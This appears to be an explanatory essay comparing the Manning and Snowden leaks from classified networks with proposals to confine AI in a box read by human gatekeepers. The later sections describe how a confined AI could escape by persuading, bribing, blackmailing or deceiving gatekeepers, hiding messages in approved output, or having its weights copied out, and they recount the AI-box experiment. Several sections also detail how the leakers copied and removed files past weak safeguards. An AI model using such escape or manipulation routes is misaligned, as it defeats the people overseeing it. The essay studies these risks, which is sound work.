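# Insider leaks from isolated classified networks and what they imply for human gatekeepers of AI

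## How classified networks are isolated, and what an AI box borrows from them

The United States government keeps classified files on computer networks that have no open connection to the internet. Some AI safety researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems that they cannot yet trust, in which the system runs on an isolated computer, people read what it produces, and nothing else gets out. The record of the classified networks is relevant to that proposal because outsiders had no open route in, and the largest known leaks came from *insiders*, meaning people with authorized access to a protected system. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst whose material appeared in 2010, and Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor who went public in 2013, each took hundreds of thousands of files or more.

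### What isolation meant on SIPRNet

The network at the center of the 2010 leaks was SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, which the Defense Department runs for information classified up to Secret, the level below Top Secret. In *Joint Statement for the Record*, the department's Senate testimony after the leaks, Takai and Ferguson (2011) compared it to a classified internet. The department created it in the mid-1990s. Every connection has physical protection, and encryption separates the traffic from everything outside, so someone who taps a line should get nothing readable. Each user needs a Secret clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. In 2011 the network connected about 2,000 Defense Department locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the department.

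Within this boundary SIPRNet was fairly open. Each organization ran its own local network, chose which information to share with the wider network, and mostly put it on web pages that users could find with a search engine. A single search could return links from any connected agency whose site the user was allowed to access. Many sites required a password, but Takai and Ferguson explained that administering thousands of passwords takes a lot of labor and that it is hard to determine who should have one. They counted the large amount of data with little or no access control among the major causes of the leak.

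Officials and reporters often call such networks "air-gapped". *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) used the term for physical separation from the internet. Strictly, an *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. A computer with no cable or radio link has one. SIPRNet fits the term only loosely, since *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) described it and its top-secret counterpart, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), as having very thin connections to the public internet.

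For leaks, though, the network's limited connections to the outside probably matter less than its size. Even a perfect gap around 2,000 sites would leave several hundred thousand people inside it, and a gap does nothing to restrain them.

### Why so many people had access

The breadth was deliberate. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the official commission of inquiry found that agencies had failed to share information that might have helped prevent the attacks, and Congress passed several laws to make agencies share more. At a hearing in March 2011, Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote one of those laws, restated its aim of replacing the "need to know" with the "need to share". Under the older need-to-know rule, a reader must have both a clearance and a job-related reason to see a document. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs published the hearing's transcript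 in 2012 as *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*.

The State Department's cables, the written reports that embassies send to Washington, reached SIPRNet as part of this change. Under the older system, the department sent cables to more than 65 agencies according to requirements each agency had listed in advance. *Statement of Ambassador Patrick Kennedy* (Kennedy, 2011) describes a second route, a database called Net Centric Diplomacy that people could reach through SIPRNet. Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, told the senators that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had asked for the database and paid for it. It received some 250,000 cables, while the older system carried about 2.4 million in the same period.

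Collins asked why a private could read cables about countries unrelated to the private's assignment. Kennedy answered that the State Department could not sensibly decide, for each of 65 agencies, which private or lieutenant should see which cable, so the receiving agency took responsibility for controlling its own people. Thomas Ferguson, the Defense Department's principal deputy under secretary for intelligence, told the same hearing that the owner of each SIPRNet site decided who could open it. The two answers suggest that nobody was matching particular readers to particular cables. Kennedy's written statement offers a partial explanation. With what he called the "post-9/11 mindset", people treated sharing as a technical problem, and technical experts began removing barriers before anyone had decided what should be shared.

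The department went further in the war zones. Ferguson told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that "we took a risk" by letting people in the theater access databases across SIPRNet, download what they found and carry it to other systems so that forces could move quickly. These people had clearances, and most of the attention was on outside intruders. Corin Stone, who oversaw information sharing for the intelligence agencies, said that "in the final analysis our system is based on trust".

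### Carrying data across the gap by hand

Military units had to move data from SIPRNet to coalition partners' networks and to weapons platforms, but SIPRNet's isolation meant they often had no connection to use. They relied instead on *removable media*, meaning discs, memory cards and USB drives carried by hand between unconnected machines. Many agencies in the continental United States had closed the relevant ports a decade or more earlier, according to Ferguson, but units in the field kept theirs open for speed. Two internal studies after the 2010 leaks concluded that these units had come to depend too heavily on removable media.

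An earlier warning came in 2008, with a breach that William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, called the most significant ever of US military computers. According to the official account in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010), a foreign intelligence agency put malicious code on a flash drive, somebody inserted the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the code spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. Garamone (2010), in *Lynn*, a Defense Department news report, added that the person was using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Until then, Lynn said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

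The program, which a Finnish security firm named Agent.btz, copied itself onto any thumb drive plugged into an infected machine, and the drive could then infect the next machine. It searched for documents to steal and sent out signals, or "beacons", to reach a master computer for instructions on which files to take and how to transmit them. NSA analysts noticed the beacons in October 2008 and, as Nakashima reported, found the program on both SIPRNet and JWICS. Removing it meant taking computers offline one by one and reformatting their drives. In November the department banned thumb drives worldwide, which annoyed officers who used them to download combat imagery and share reports.

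Parts of this story remain uncertain. Some of the troops who worked to contain the program told Shachtman that the claim of a deliberate foreign attack was hard to back up, and Nakashima's sources disagreed about whether Russian spies or Russian criminals had made it. No one identified the person who carried it in. Investigators collected thousands of thumb drives but gave up the search for the original. Officials made an informed guess that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan had probably used a drive in an infected computer at an internet cafe and then plugged it into a classified machine.

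Officials also told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged of Agent.btz reaching its master computer or delivering any secret documents. If they were right, a person carried the code in, but the code couldn't send documents out because it apparently never found a working connection. A person can carry documents out on a disc without a connection, as Manning did. The ban on thumb drives had left machines in the war zone able to write compact discs, and the department disabled writing on most SIPRNet machines only after the 2010 leaks.

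The carrier of Agent.btz and the two leakers all had permission to use the machines, but they differed in what they knew. An *unwitting insider* helps a breach without knowing it, as the owner of that thumb drive probably did. A *disloyal insider* knowingly breaks the rules of access. The term here covers any motive, so it includes both a paid spy and someone who thinks the public has a right to the documents.

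### The AI box and its gatekeeper

An *AI box* is a proposal to run an AI system on an isolated computer with narrow, supervised channels in and out. The *gatekeeper* is the person who reads the system's output and decides what leaves the box or what people act on.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) explains why developers might want an AI box, or container. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of task.) Developers learn what a new system can do, and what it is inclined to do, mainly by testing it. Testing a capable enough system may itself be dangerous, because the system might tamper with the test, copy itself elsewhere or convince its operators to do something harmful. Even the tests meant to show whether testing is safe may carry these risks. A container is meant to let developers run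 the tests despite them.

The proposal has come in several forms. Babcock and colleagues credited earlier work by Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concludes that even this design presents considerable challenges. A stricter version houses the AI in a simulated world, where people can watch it without talking to it. It also tries to keep out information about human beings, because a system that understands human psychology could use that knowledge to manipulate the people watching it. A language model does not meet this second condition, because it learns from enormous amounts of human writing.

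No AI box can be both useful and completely sealed. Someone has to observe the system for it to be useful, and observing it lets out information that may affect what that person does. Designs therefore differ in how much they let through, and tighter ones have greater drawbacks. Babcock and colleagues discussed Yampolskiy's proposal to limit the system to answering a small number of multiple-choice questions. They thought this would prevent the system from persuading someone to release it, but would also make it much less useful and much harder to develop and study. The Defense Department faced a similar choice with SIPRNet after 2001 and chose usefulness over tighter isolation.

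They also doubted that an air gap would be enough. Cutting the connections reduces the number of ways in and out, but it does not stop the system from corrupting the test records or the hardware it runs on. They warned that developers may also create unintended connections to get around a technical problem, which is close to what happened with thumb drives in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The parts of the two arrangements correspond roughly as follows.

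| Classified network | AI box |
|---|---|
| The closed network | The isolated computer that runs the AI system |
| The cleared user | The gatekeeper |
| Removable media | Output that the gatekeeper approves |
| The files on the network | The system's output, and its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model |

The match is closest in the second row, where both arrangements need a person who has access. Takai and Ferguson hoped to tie each user's access to a role but conceded that a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts of data to do the job. Similarly, a gatekeeper cannot judge an AI's output without reading it.

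Both kinds of insider also have a counterpart in an AI box. A disloyal gatekeeper could copy the model weights onto a drive and walk out with them. Since whoever has the weights can run the model, this would repeat the leaks almost exactly. An unwitting gatekeeper could approve something that looks harmless, such as Babcock and colleagues' example of an image that contains a hidden message or exploits a flaw in the software that opens it. Persuasion can produce either kind of insider, a disloyal one if the model talks the gatekeeper into knowingly breaking the rules, or an unwitting one if it deceives the gatekeeper about what the output will do.

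The match is worst in the last row. The cables on SIPRNet were not written to get anyone to release them, and Manning and Snowden had their own reasons for taking files, but a confined AI system's output could come from a process that takes the reader's reaction into account. Agent.btz is closer in one respect, because it was a program inside a closed network that tried to get data out, but it had no way to address a person. The scale also differs, since SIPRNet had several hundred thousand users and a box might have a handful of gatekeepers, whom its owners could choose and watch much more closely.

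There are three main views on how much these similarities and differences matter. One is that whoever reads the output is the weak point of any box, because isolation does not stop that person from taking out what the barrier keeps in. Another is that the leaks came from lax management of people, and that better controls, such as requiring two authorized people to act together before any data leaves, would have stopped them and could also protect a box. The third is that leakers are the wrong comparison, because they chose to break the rules for their own reasons, whereas the main danger with a box is an honest gatekeeper who approves harmful output that they cannot recognize as harmful.

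## How Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden took the files out

Which of these views fits the leaks depends partly on what Manning and Snowden did at their desks. The evidence is better for Manning. Army investigators testified about her computers at a pretrial hearing in December 2011, where her lawyers could question them, and in February 2013 she pleaded guilty to 10 of 22 charges and read her own account to the court. Snowden left the country before anyone was looking for him, so the evidence about his methods has not been tested at trial. The fullest official account comes from a congressional committee that did not speak to him.

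### An analyst's ordinary access

Manning was 21 when she arrived at Forward Operating Base Hammer, in Iraq, in October 2009. (Documents from the time use her former first name, Bradley.) As an "all-source" intelligence analyst, she combined reports of every kind to show commanders what threats they faced. She read a statement in court, which the journalist Alexa O'Brien (2013) transcribed in *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*. Manning said that she "looked anywhere and everywhere for information" and that her superiors expected this of an analyst.

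Manning had unlimited access to two databases of field reports, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan. In late December 2009, Captain Steven Lim emailed all the analysts in her section a link to the State Department's Net Centric Diplomacy database and told them to use the cables in their work. Witnesses at her pretrial hearing said that the cables needed no password and that no rule prohibited downloading them, according to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*.

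David Shaver, the Army investigator who examined Manning's two SIPRNet workstations, agreed under cross-examination that analysts could properly use them to look at the State Department's server. O'Brien published another journalist's record of this testimony in *Transcript*. The prosecution pointed out in reply that a user still needed a password to log on to the workstation, and Manning had one.

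The other restraints on her were promises. She had signed two nondisclosure agreements and a policy on acceptable use of the network, according to the Army appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Manning*, published on FindLaw. In 2008 she had made a slide show on operations security that advised against posting sensitive information on the internet.

### The first disc

The first large batch was the SigActs ("significant activities"), short field reports that units file after events such as a roadside bomb or a firefight. Manning said she first copied them as a backup, because the analysts' laptops kept crashing, the SIPRNet connection was slow, and her training had taught her to keep spare copies. Starting in late December 2009, she exported one month of reports at a time while she did other work. Each of the two databases took about a week. She compressed both to fit on one rewritable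 disc, which she labeled and left in the open in the secure workspace's conference room.

Manning also said that she had no plan to release anything when she made the disc. Investigators could confirm the timing but not her intention. On her external hard drive, forensic contractor Mark Johnson found a text file dated November 30, 2009, about a month before the copying began. It contained contact details for Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Manning said she had started following WikiLeaks out of curiosity about how it got its material.

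On January 8, 2010, Manning put the disc in the cargo pocket of her uniform, finished her shift and walked out with it. She copied the contents to her own laptop in her quarters and later returned the disc to the conference room. She then moved the files to her camera's memory card and took the card home to the United States on leave.

Manning called the *Washington Post*, but felt that the reporter did not take her seriously. She also left a message with the *New York Times*, which did not call back. By her own account, she uploaded the files to WikiLeaks on February 3, though the appeals court put the upload in January. Investigators later recovered the memory card and found an encrypted file on it, which they opened with the password she also used for her laptop. The file contained about 91,000 reports from Afghanistan and 400,000 from Iraq. Shaver compared these reports line by line with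 the ones on WikiLeaks and concluded that the card held the source files.

### Music, films and rewritable discs

Like other SIPRNet machines in the war zone, Manning's two workstations had disabled USB ports but could still write discs, as Shaver confirmed by burning one. Her brigade used discs to give information to the Iraqi forces it was training. Captain Thomas Cherepko, who was responsible for the brigade's network security, testified that there was no technical restriction on copying classified files to a disc. He said the "only prevention was trust that a soldier would not do that", according to the record O'Brien published in *Witness*.

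Soldiers could bring in their own music CDs, and there was no system for checking whether classified information left the building, according to WL Central's *Summary of PFC Bradley Manning's Pre-Trial Hearing, Dec 16-18* (2011). Lim described unmarked discs strewn about the workspace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Testimony in Manning's WikiLeaks case shows breadth of evidence*.

Sergeant Daniel Padgett testified that soldiers could listen to music and watch films as long as they did not use rewritable discs, according to Courthouse News' *Witness Ties Bradley Manning to Wikileaks*. That rule might have mattered, because a rewritable disc lets someone bring in music and leave with data. But analysts also used rewritable discs for backups, so a soldier holding one did not look out of place.

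Cherepko noticed that people were breaking the rules. He kept deleting music from the brigade's shared SIPRNet drive, but it kept coming back. He told his supervisor and the brigade's executive officer about the unauthorized programs, and testified that he was "not aware of any actions that were taken", according to the Mail & Guardian's *'WikiLeaker' hearing told of Iraq base's security lapses* (2011).

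He had also never submitted the paperwork to certify the network as meeting the department's minimum security standards, and he did not know how to. The Army admonished him for this in March 2011. When investigators asked for the acceptable-use policy that Manning had signed, he could not find it or the one he had signed himself.

The best-known detail of the case, that Manning hid the data on a disc labeled "Lady Gaga", comes from her online chat in May 2010 with Adrian Lamo, a convicted hacker. The appeals court quoted the chat at length. Lamo asked if she had got the cables out on discs. She answered "perhaps", and wrote that she would bring in a rewritable music disc labeled with something like "Lady Gaga", erase the music and write a compressed file in its place.

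Her court statement three years later mentions no such disc. She may have used the trick for only some batches. By her own description she hardly needed it, because "everyone just sat at their workstations" watching videos and burning discs.

### Copying the cables with wget

After her leave, Manning sent some smaller items by the same route. One was a cable about a banking dispute between Iceland, Britain and the Netherlands, which WikiLeaks published within hours. Another was a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees.

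Saving a large collection of web pages by hand would have meant opening each one, so Manning used wget, a free program that automatically downloads everything on a list of web addresses. She downloaded wget on a laptop connected to the unclassified network and moved it to her SIPRNet workstation on a disc, which was also how she took the files out.

Manning said she first used wget on March 7, 2010, to collect assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. She took about 700 assessments. According to O'Brien in *Witness*, Shaver also dated the first use of wget to early March. The appeals court, however, wrote that Manning installed it late in the month.

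Cherepko testified that the brigade had not authorized wget and that only administrators could install programs. O'Brien's *Transcript* records that Jihrleah Showman, who had been Manning's team leader, did not know what wget was and had never needed it for the same job. The defense replied that wget is a data-mining tool and that mining data is an intelligence analyst's job. Shaver agreed with both points.

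Manning downloaded the cables from March 28 to April 9, running several copies of wget in the background during her normal work. She took them to her quarters on a disc on April 10 and uploaded them. An update that she downloaded in early May was corrupted and never reached WikiLeaks.

In all, WikiLeaks received 251,287 cables, more than 400,000 reports from Iraq and about 90,000 from Afghanistan. The appeals court said that a corrupted file kept Manning from uploading everything, which is hard to reconcile with that total unless the court was referring to the May update.

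The court also had to decide whether Manning had exceeded her authorized access to the State Department's database, which is a crime separate from leaking. Her lawyers argued that she was authorized to open the cables. The judges upheld the conviction because she had used wget to bypass the normal web portal and contact the server directly. They wrote in the opinion, available on FindLaw, that it would have been "a different issue" if she had clicked through the portal for each of the 75 or so cables in the charge.

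### How the Army found out

A network sensor recorded the copying from the start, logging which computers connected to each other, when, and how much data passed between them. On March 28, the day Manning said she began copying the cables, it logged 52,135 connections between her workstation and the State Department's server. It logged about 149,000 on one day in early April and around 800,000 in total from March to May. A connection is not the same as a downloaded file, but these counts are too high for someone reading cables one by one.

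Shaver's team drew up these figures after the arrest. Nothing in the testimony indicates that anyone looked at them during the copying.

Other signs went unnoticed. Manning had searched for information on WikiLeaks and Assange more than 100 times on her work computer, according to eWeek, and Shaver thought many of her searches "seemed out of place". In April, after WikiLeaks published the helicopter video, one of her supervisors, Captain Casey Fulton, said she doubted it was authentic. Manning emailed Fulton the WikiLeaks version and a link to the copy on the unit's shared drive so that she could compare them. Fulton later testified that the unit had only a few supervisors and "we can't supervise everyone every second of the day".

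People in the unit did worry about Manning, but for reasons unrelated to the files. Before the deployment, Showman had told a senior sergeant that she thought Manning was unstable and should not deploy or work with classified material. In April 2010 Manning emailed a supervisor about her struggle with her gender identity. Lim, who saw the email only after her arrest, said it might have led him to deny her access to the unit's computers. On May 8 she lost her place in the secure workspace for punching Showman. If her superiors had acted on these concerns sooner, they could have stopped the leaks, but only by luck.

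Lamo exposed Manning after she told him what she had done. She began chatting with him on May 20, he reported her to law enforcement on May 25, and the Army put her in pretrial confinement around May 30. Lamo gave different accounts of his reasons. He had told the *Guardian* that the decision was "thrust" upon him, but Courthouse News reported that he said in court that the acts she admitted to were "so egregious that it required that response". It's hard to tell when the Army would have identified Manning if she had kept quiet. The arrest came too late to get anything back, since WikiLeaks already had the cables and began publishing them in bulk that November.

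At the pretrial hearing, Manning's lawyers suggested that the forensic evidence did not prove who had copied the files. Several analysts shared one of the workstations, and her own laptop started up without a password. "I cannot put somebody at the keyboard, no", Johnson conceded, according to the Press Herald. Her guilty plea settled most of the question of who had done the copying.

### Snowden's downloads

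Snowden was a *privileged user*, an insider whose account can access or change things that ordinary users cannot. He worked as a systems administrator for Dell under a contract with the NSA, and moved to the agency's site in Hawaii at the end of March 2012. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers.

The main source for what Snowden did there is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016). The committee's staff spent two years on it, requested hundreds of documents and visited his last two workplaces. To avoid interfering with a prosecution, they did not interview Snowden or others whom the Justice Department had identified as possible witnesses. They also did not interview his co-workers or supervisors, but spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The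 committee's account of his conduct in the office is therefore third-hand. The passages on his methods are probably more reliable because they rest largely on the NSA's forensic work, but officials blacked out parts of these passages before release.

The vetting that gave Snowden access had gaps. His last background reinvestigation, which a contractor finished in May 2011, did not include his former supervisors at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), with whom he had clashed repeatedly. It relied on two character references, his mother and his girlfriend. He then took a polygraph test before moving to Hawaii. The first result was inconclusive, and he passed on the second attempt.

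Snowden began mass downloading on July 12, 2012. He used wget, the same program Manning had used, and a similar one called DownThemAll. The NSA kept both on its classified networks for administrators, so Snowden, unlike Manning, did not have to bring in his own tools. He gave the programs lists of web addresses, and where an internal site numbered its pages, he wrote a short script to collect them in order. The committee emphasized that none of his methods required advanced computer skills.

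Snowden then went beyond what his job required, using his administrator access to search other NSA employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. Some of the drives belonged to people deciding on a job he had applied for, and he searched them for files about hiring and promotion. According to the committee, he also asked several colleagues for their security credentials so he could reach information that his own access didn't cover.

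The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but Snowden's copying did not trigger them because his legitimate work already involved transferring large amounts of data.

Snowden first saved the files to his own network drive. At some point in 2012, one fellow systems administrator did notice that the drive took up far more space than most other people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation consistent with his job. The committee mentioned no further step by the colleague, who seems to have dropped the matter, and Snowden went on collecting files until the following spring.

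It's hard to blame the colleague much. Snowden's answer was plausible, and to check it the colleague would have had to go through the files or take the matter to a manager. But this was the only time in either case that somebody saw evidence of the copying, understood that it was unusual and asked the person responsible about it.

### The workstation and the way out

Snowden still had to get the files from the network onto removable media. Moving data out of a protected system without permission is called *exfiltration*, and he seems to have planned it around a change in the office computers.

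NSA Hawaii was replacing ordinary desktop computers, or "thick clients", with "thin clients", which are little more than a screen and keyboard, with the processing and storage on a central server. As a stopgap, the site also ran the new virtual desktops on thick clients, partly because it had recently bought many of them. In late August 2012 Snowden requested one of these "thin-on-thick" workstations. They were common at the site, so he needed no special approval.

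Snowden knew that the NSA logged everything users did on thick clients while connected to the network. Officials blacked out the next lines of the committee's account, so the exact loophole is not public. The surrounding text suggests that the auditing had a gap when the machine was off the network. The committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about this weakness.

In late March 2013 Snowden moved to a different contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst helping to defend military networks. The job gave him access to more documents, and he took many of them. His new desk did not have a thin-on-thick workstation, so he drove 20 minutes to his old building after hours and used his old desk. According to the committee, he had no other reason to go there. His old access apparently still worked, and the committee did not mention anyone asking why he was back.

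On May 15 Snowden told his supervisor he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on June 3, the first working day after his leave ended. It reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the same day the *Guardian* published the first article based on his documents. He revealed himself as the source on June 9. As with Manning, the first clear warning came from outside the monitoring systems, this time when he didn't return to work and a newspaper published the leak.

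### What remains in dispute about Snowden

Officials usually cite the committee's figure of 1.5 million documents, which is the intelligence agencies' assessment of what Snowden removed from two classified networks, NSANet and JWICS. It excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an Army messaging system. The figure is less certain than it looks. Officials could reconstruct much of what he did on the network, but that does not show what he carried to Hong Kong. Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA at the time of the leaks, said in a 2014 interview that the agency could count what Snowden had touched but not what he had taken with him.

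By August 2016 news outlets had published or referred to less than a tenth of one percent of the 1.5 million documents, or fewer than 1,500. The Defense Department reviewed all of them anyway, on the cautious assumption that an adversary might have any of them. Snowden has insisted that he did not share the full set with anyone. He probably took at least hundreds of thousands of documents, and the exact number matters little for understanding how he did it.

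Snowden's use of borrowed credentials is harder to assess. The committee wrote that he got them "through misleading means" from colleagues who did not know what he was doing, and that one of them lost a security clearance and resigned. It did not make public what he told them. In January 2014 Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking "an army of co-workers", but one or two colleagues could still have let him use a login, and the resignation suggests that at least one did. If so, that colleague became an unwitting insider by granting an ordinary request from a disloyal one.

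### Their reasons, and what their critics say

Manning told the court that she wanted Americans to see what the wars were like. She thought the field reports could "spark a domestic debate on the role of the military". The helicopter video disturbed her because of how the crew talked about the people they were killing, and because the military had not given Reuters a copy. She also found that Iraqi police had detained 15 people for printing what turned out to be a critique of corruption in the prime minister's cabinet. When she reported this, she said, an officer told her to "drop it". As for the cables, she believed governments should make fewer secret deals. She had told Lamo in 2010 that she could have sold the material to Russia or China but that it belonged in the public domain.

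The prosecution presented Manning as someone who knew the rules, had taught them to others and broke them anyway. One prosecutor told the court-martial that the case showed "what happens when arrogance meets access to classified information". Prosecutors also offered evidence that Osama bin Laden had asked for and received the Afghanistan reports after their publication. Manning gave the accusation of recklessness some support by admitting that the cables were the one release she was not "absolutely certain" would do no harm to the United States.

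The judge acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, but convicted her of most of the others and sentenced her to 35 years. President Barack Obama shortened the sentence to about seven years in 2017. The next year, the appeals court held that she had no First Amendment right to make the disclosures (Knight Institute, *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning*, 2018).

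The two sides also differ on how far WikiLeaks influenced Manning. According to the appeals court, she searched government databases for items that WikiLeaks had solicited on its website, and asked Assange for help moving around SIPRNet anonymously. Manning said that nobody at WikiLeaks pressured her and that the decisions were hers. But she also described near-daily conversations with a contact there, probably Assange, when she had few friends in her unit. She asked him whether the Guantánamo files would be useful before she downloaded them. Looking back, she called the dynamics of the friendship "artificial" and said that she had valued it more than he did. This is the closest either case comes to an outsider using conversation to influence an insider.

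Snowden presented himself as a whistleblower. He told the *Guardian* that he did not want to live in a society "that does these sorts of things", meaning mass surveillance. The newspaper's first article from his documents was about an order under which the NSA collected the phone records of millions of Americans. Snowden later said that his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, denied to Congress that the NSA knowingly collected data on millions of Americans. Snowden also said that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials, and that as a contractor he had no legal protection if he complained formally.

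The committee rejected nearly all of this. It found no evidence that he had raised concerns about surveillance with anyone in authority, and it argued that both a 1998 law and a Defense Department regulation covered him, though it acknowledged that the law does not explicitly prohibit reprisals. It also said that most of the documents concerned military and intelligence programs of interest to foreign adversaries and had nothing to do with privacy. The download programs took whatever was on the pages he listed.

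The dates are the strongest part of the committee's case. Snowden began the downloads eight months before Clapper testified, and he contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 and the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January 2013. The testimony may have settled his decision, but it cannot be why he started collecting files or looking for journalists.

The committee's own suggestion, that Snowden acted out of resentment, is weaker. The committee pointed to an argument in June 2012, when a manager sarcastically asked who had installed a faulty software patch. Snowden copied a senior executive into his reply, and another official rebuked him. He began the mass downloads about three weeks later. But by then he had apologized and the manager had accepted the apology, so the timing alone does not show that resentment was his motive.

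Snowden's co-workers gave conflicting accounts of his views. One, from an earlier posting, remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. Another, who had heard him defend Manning, said that Snowden did not think the NSA was violating Americans' privacy and had no concerns about the legality of its work. Someone planning a leak might well hide his opinions.

The committee called Snowden "a serial exaggerator and fabricator", but in its summary it sometimes made firmer claims than its evidence supported. It stated there that he never obtained the equivalent of a high school degree, while a footnote mentions an associate of his who claimed to have seen official records of one, from 2004. The committee had a reason to doubt this claim, since Snowden wrote in 2006 that he had no degree of any kind, but it left the conflict out of the summary. Its criticisms of his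 character therefore call for some caution, although they have little bearing on how he copied the files.

### The safeguards at each step

Most of the safeguards Manning and Snowden met worked only if users followed the rules or if somebody thought to question activity that looked like normal work, so neither had to get past much security. The committee concluded that fairly simple controls on copying would have stopped Snowden or sharply reduced what he took.

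| Step | Manning | Snowden |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Clearance and a login. Her job entitled her to read the files. | Clearance, background checks and a polygraph. He passed them, and his administrator's rights reached further than his work required. |
| Collection | A ban on unauthorized software. Nobody stopped her from loading wget from a disc. | Alerts for abnormal traffic. Moving large numbers of files was his job. |
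| Copying | Disabled USB ports. The machines could still write discs. | Logging of what users did. His type of workstation left a gap in it. |
| Removal | Rules on discs. Nobody checked what people carried out. | A job change that cost him the workstation. He went back to his old desk after hours. |
| Discovery | Network records of the copying. Investigators used them only after Lamo reported her. | A colleague who noticed the volume and asked. The answer fit his duties. |

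## The view that whoever reads the output is the weak point

Some people think an AI box will fail because of the person who reads its output, however well its builders isolate the machine. The strongest form of the argument has four steps.

1. A box is useful only if somebody reads the system's output and acts on it.
2. The system could persuade, bribe, frighten or fool that person.
3. Governments vet the people who handle their secrets and imprison those who leak them, and some people leak anyway.
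4. So a box guarded by people will fail once the system inside is capable enough.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. On the second, the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an AI might study its guards' beliefs, biases and state of mind, then influence them through deception, friendship, blackmail or bribery. A program with no money could still offer a bribe, such as a treatment for a gatekeeper's sick child. Even *An AI-in-a-box success model*, an essay in favor of boxing, puts persuading gatekeepers first in its list of risks.

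The last step depends on how often persuasion would work. The system needs to persuade a gatekeeper only once. If each conversation independently carries a 1 percent chance of release, the chance of at least one release in *n* conversations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 percent after 100 conversations. Developers could lower this by allowing fewer conversations or by building a system that is less inclined to try to persuade its gatekeeper. The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate. It could be far lower for a careful gatekeeper, or much higher for a system that learns from each attempt.

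### What moved the leakers

Manning and Snowden both said that things they read or saw at work moved them to act. If so, the view gains some support, because the material moved them even though nobody wrote the field reports or filmed the helicopter attack to win over an analyst. A confined model could choose its words for that purpose. If it knew of something shameful that its developer had done, it could tell the gatekeeper and would not have to lie.

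The leaks give this view only limited support, though. Hundreds of thousands of people had access to SIPRNet, and as far as anyone knows only Manning sent its cables to WikiLeaks, so the material cannot have been enough on its own. Snowden's account is weaker evidence, since his downloads began well before the testimony he called his breaking point. If only one reader in several hundred thousand reacts as Manning did, a box's five gatekeepers would probably not include such a person. The view therefore depends on a system being able to sway ordinary people, and the leaks can't show whether that is possible.

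A case at Google comes a little closer. In 2022 the company asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to investigate whether LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, used discriminatory language. He came to believe that the program was sentient. *Artificial Influence* (2023) treats this as inadvertent persuasion, made easier by long one-on-one conversations. Lemoine was an insider assigned to examine the program, and its text changed his mind about what it was. But this is a single case, and he may have been unusually receptive.

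*Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) raises the same concern about sympathy. It considers whether people could safely run a program sent by aliens on an isolated computer on the moon. Even in a strict, military-style experiment, the staff would go home "with their own feelings", and some might think it wrong to imprison a being that says it is in pain. The paper goes too far when it cites research by Armstrong and others for the claim that even well-designed boxes are useless. *Thinking inside the box* reached the weaker conclusion that there are considerable challenges. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) accepted that people remain open to manipulation but still judged question-answering systems "strictly safer" than unconfined ones.

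### Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to test the second step directly. People kept telling him that they would build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them it was friendly. He replied that such an AI could influence the minds of the people around it, whatever the digital and physical security. They answered that they could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to convince them against their will. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the experiment was meant "to show that they are wrong".

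Yudkowsky played the AI against people who doubted they could lose. The two players communicate only by typed messages for at least two hours, or longer if the gatekeeper is willing. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper declares that the AI is out, and the gatekeeper wins by lasting the two hours without doing so.

The other rules limit what can count as a win, as datawitch explains in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*:

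- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A release that the AI player gets by a trick does not count.
- The AI player may not use real-world incentives, such as paying the gatekeeper or threatening physical harm.
- Within the story, the AI player may lie, threaten and manipulate without any ethical limit.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including being irrational or dropping out of character.

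The AI player can also decide some of the facts in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can type that it is providing one, and both players must then treat the cure as real.

Yudkowsky promised the first gatekeeper $10 for holding out and the second $20. Both let him out. Others then offered him thousands of dollars if he could do the same to them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two, so gatekeepers released him in three of five games. He stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

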